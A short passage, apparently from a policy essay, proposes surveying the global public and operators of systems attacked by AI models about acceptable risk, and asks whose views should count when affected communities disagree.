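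Researchers could also test how much the choice of spokespeople matters. They would survey 1,000 people sampled worldwide and 200 people who run the kinds of systems that AI models have attacked, and ask both groups the same question about what risk is acceptable. Samples of this size would give about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 11 percentage points between the groups. If their answers were similar, the choice of spokespeople would matter much less for the decision about that risk.

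If affected communities disagreed, someone would have to decide whose views should count. Evidence cannot show whether a person with twice as much at stake deserves twice the say, or whether most of the world's people may impose a risk on the few who would suffer it first. Governments could agree in New York on a rule for such conflicts before they know whose side it would favour.
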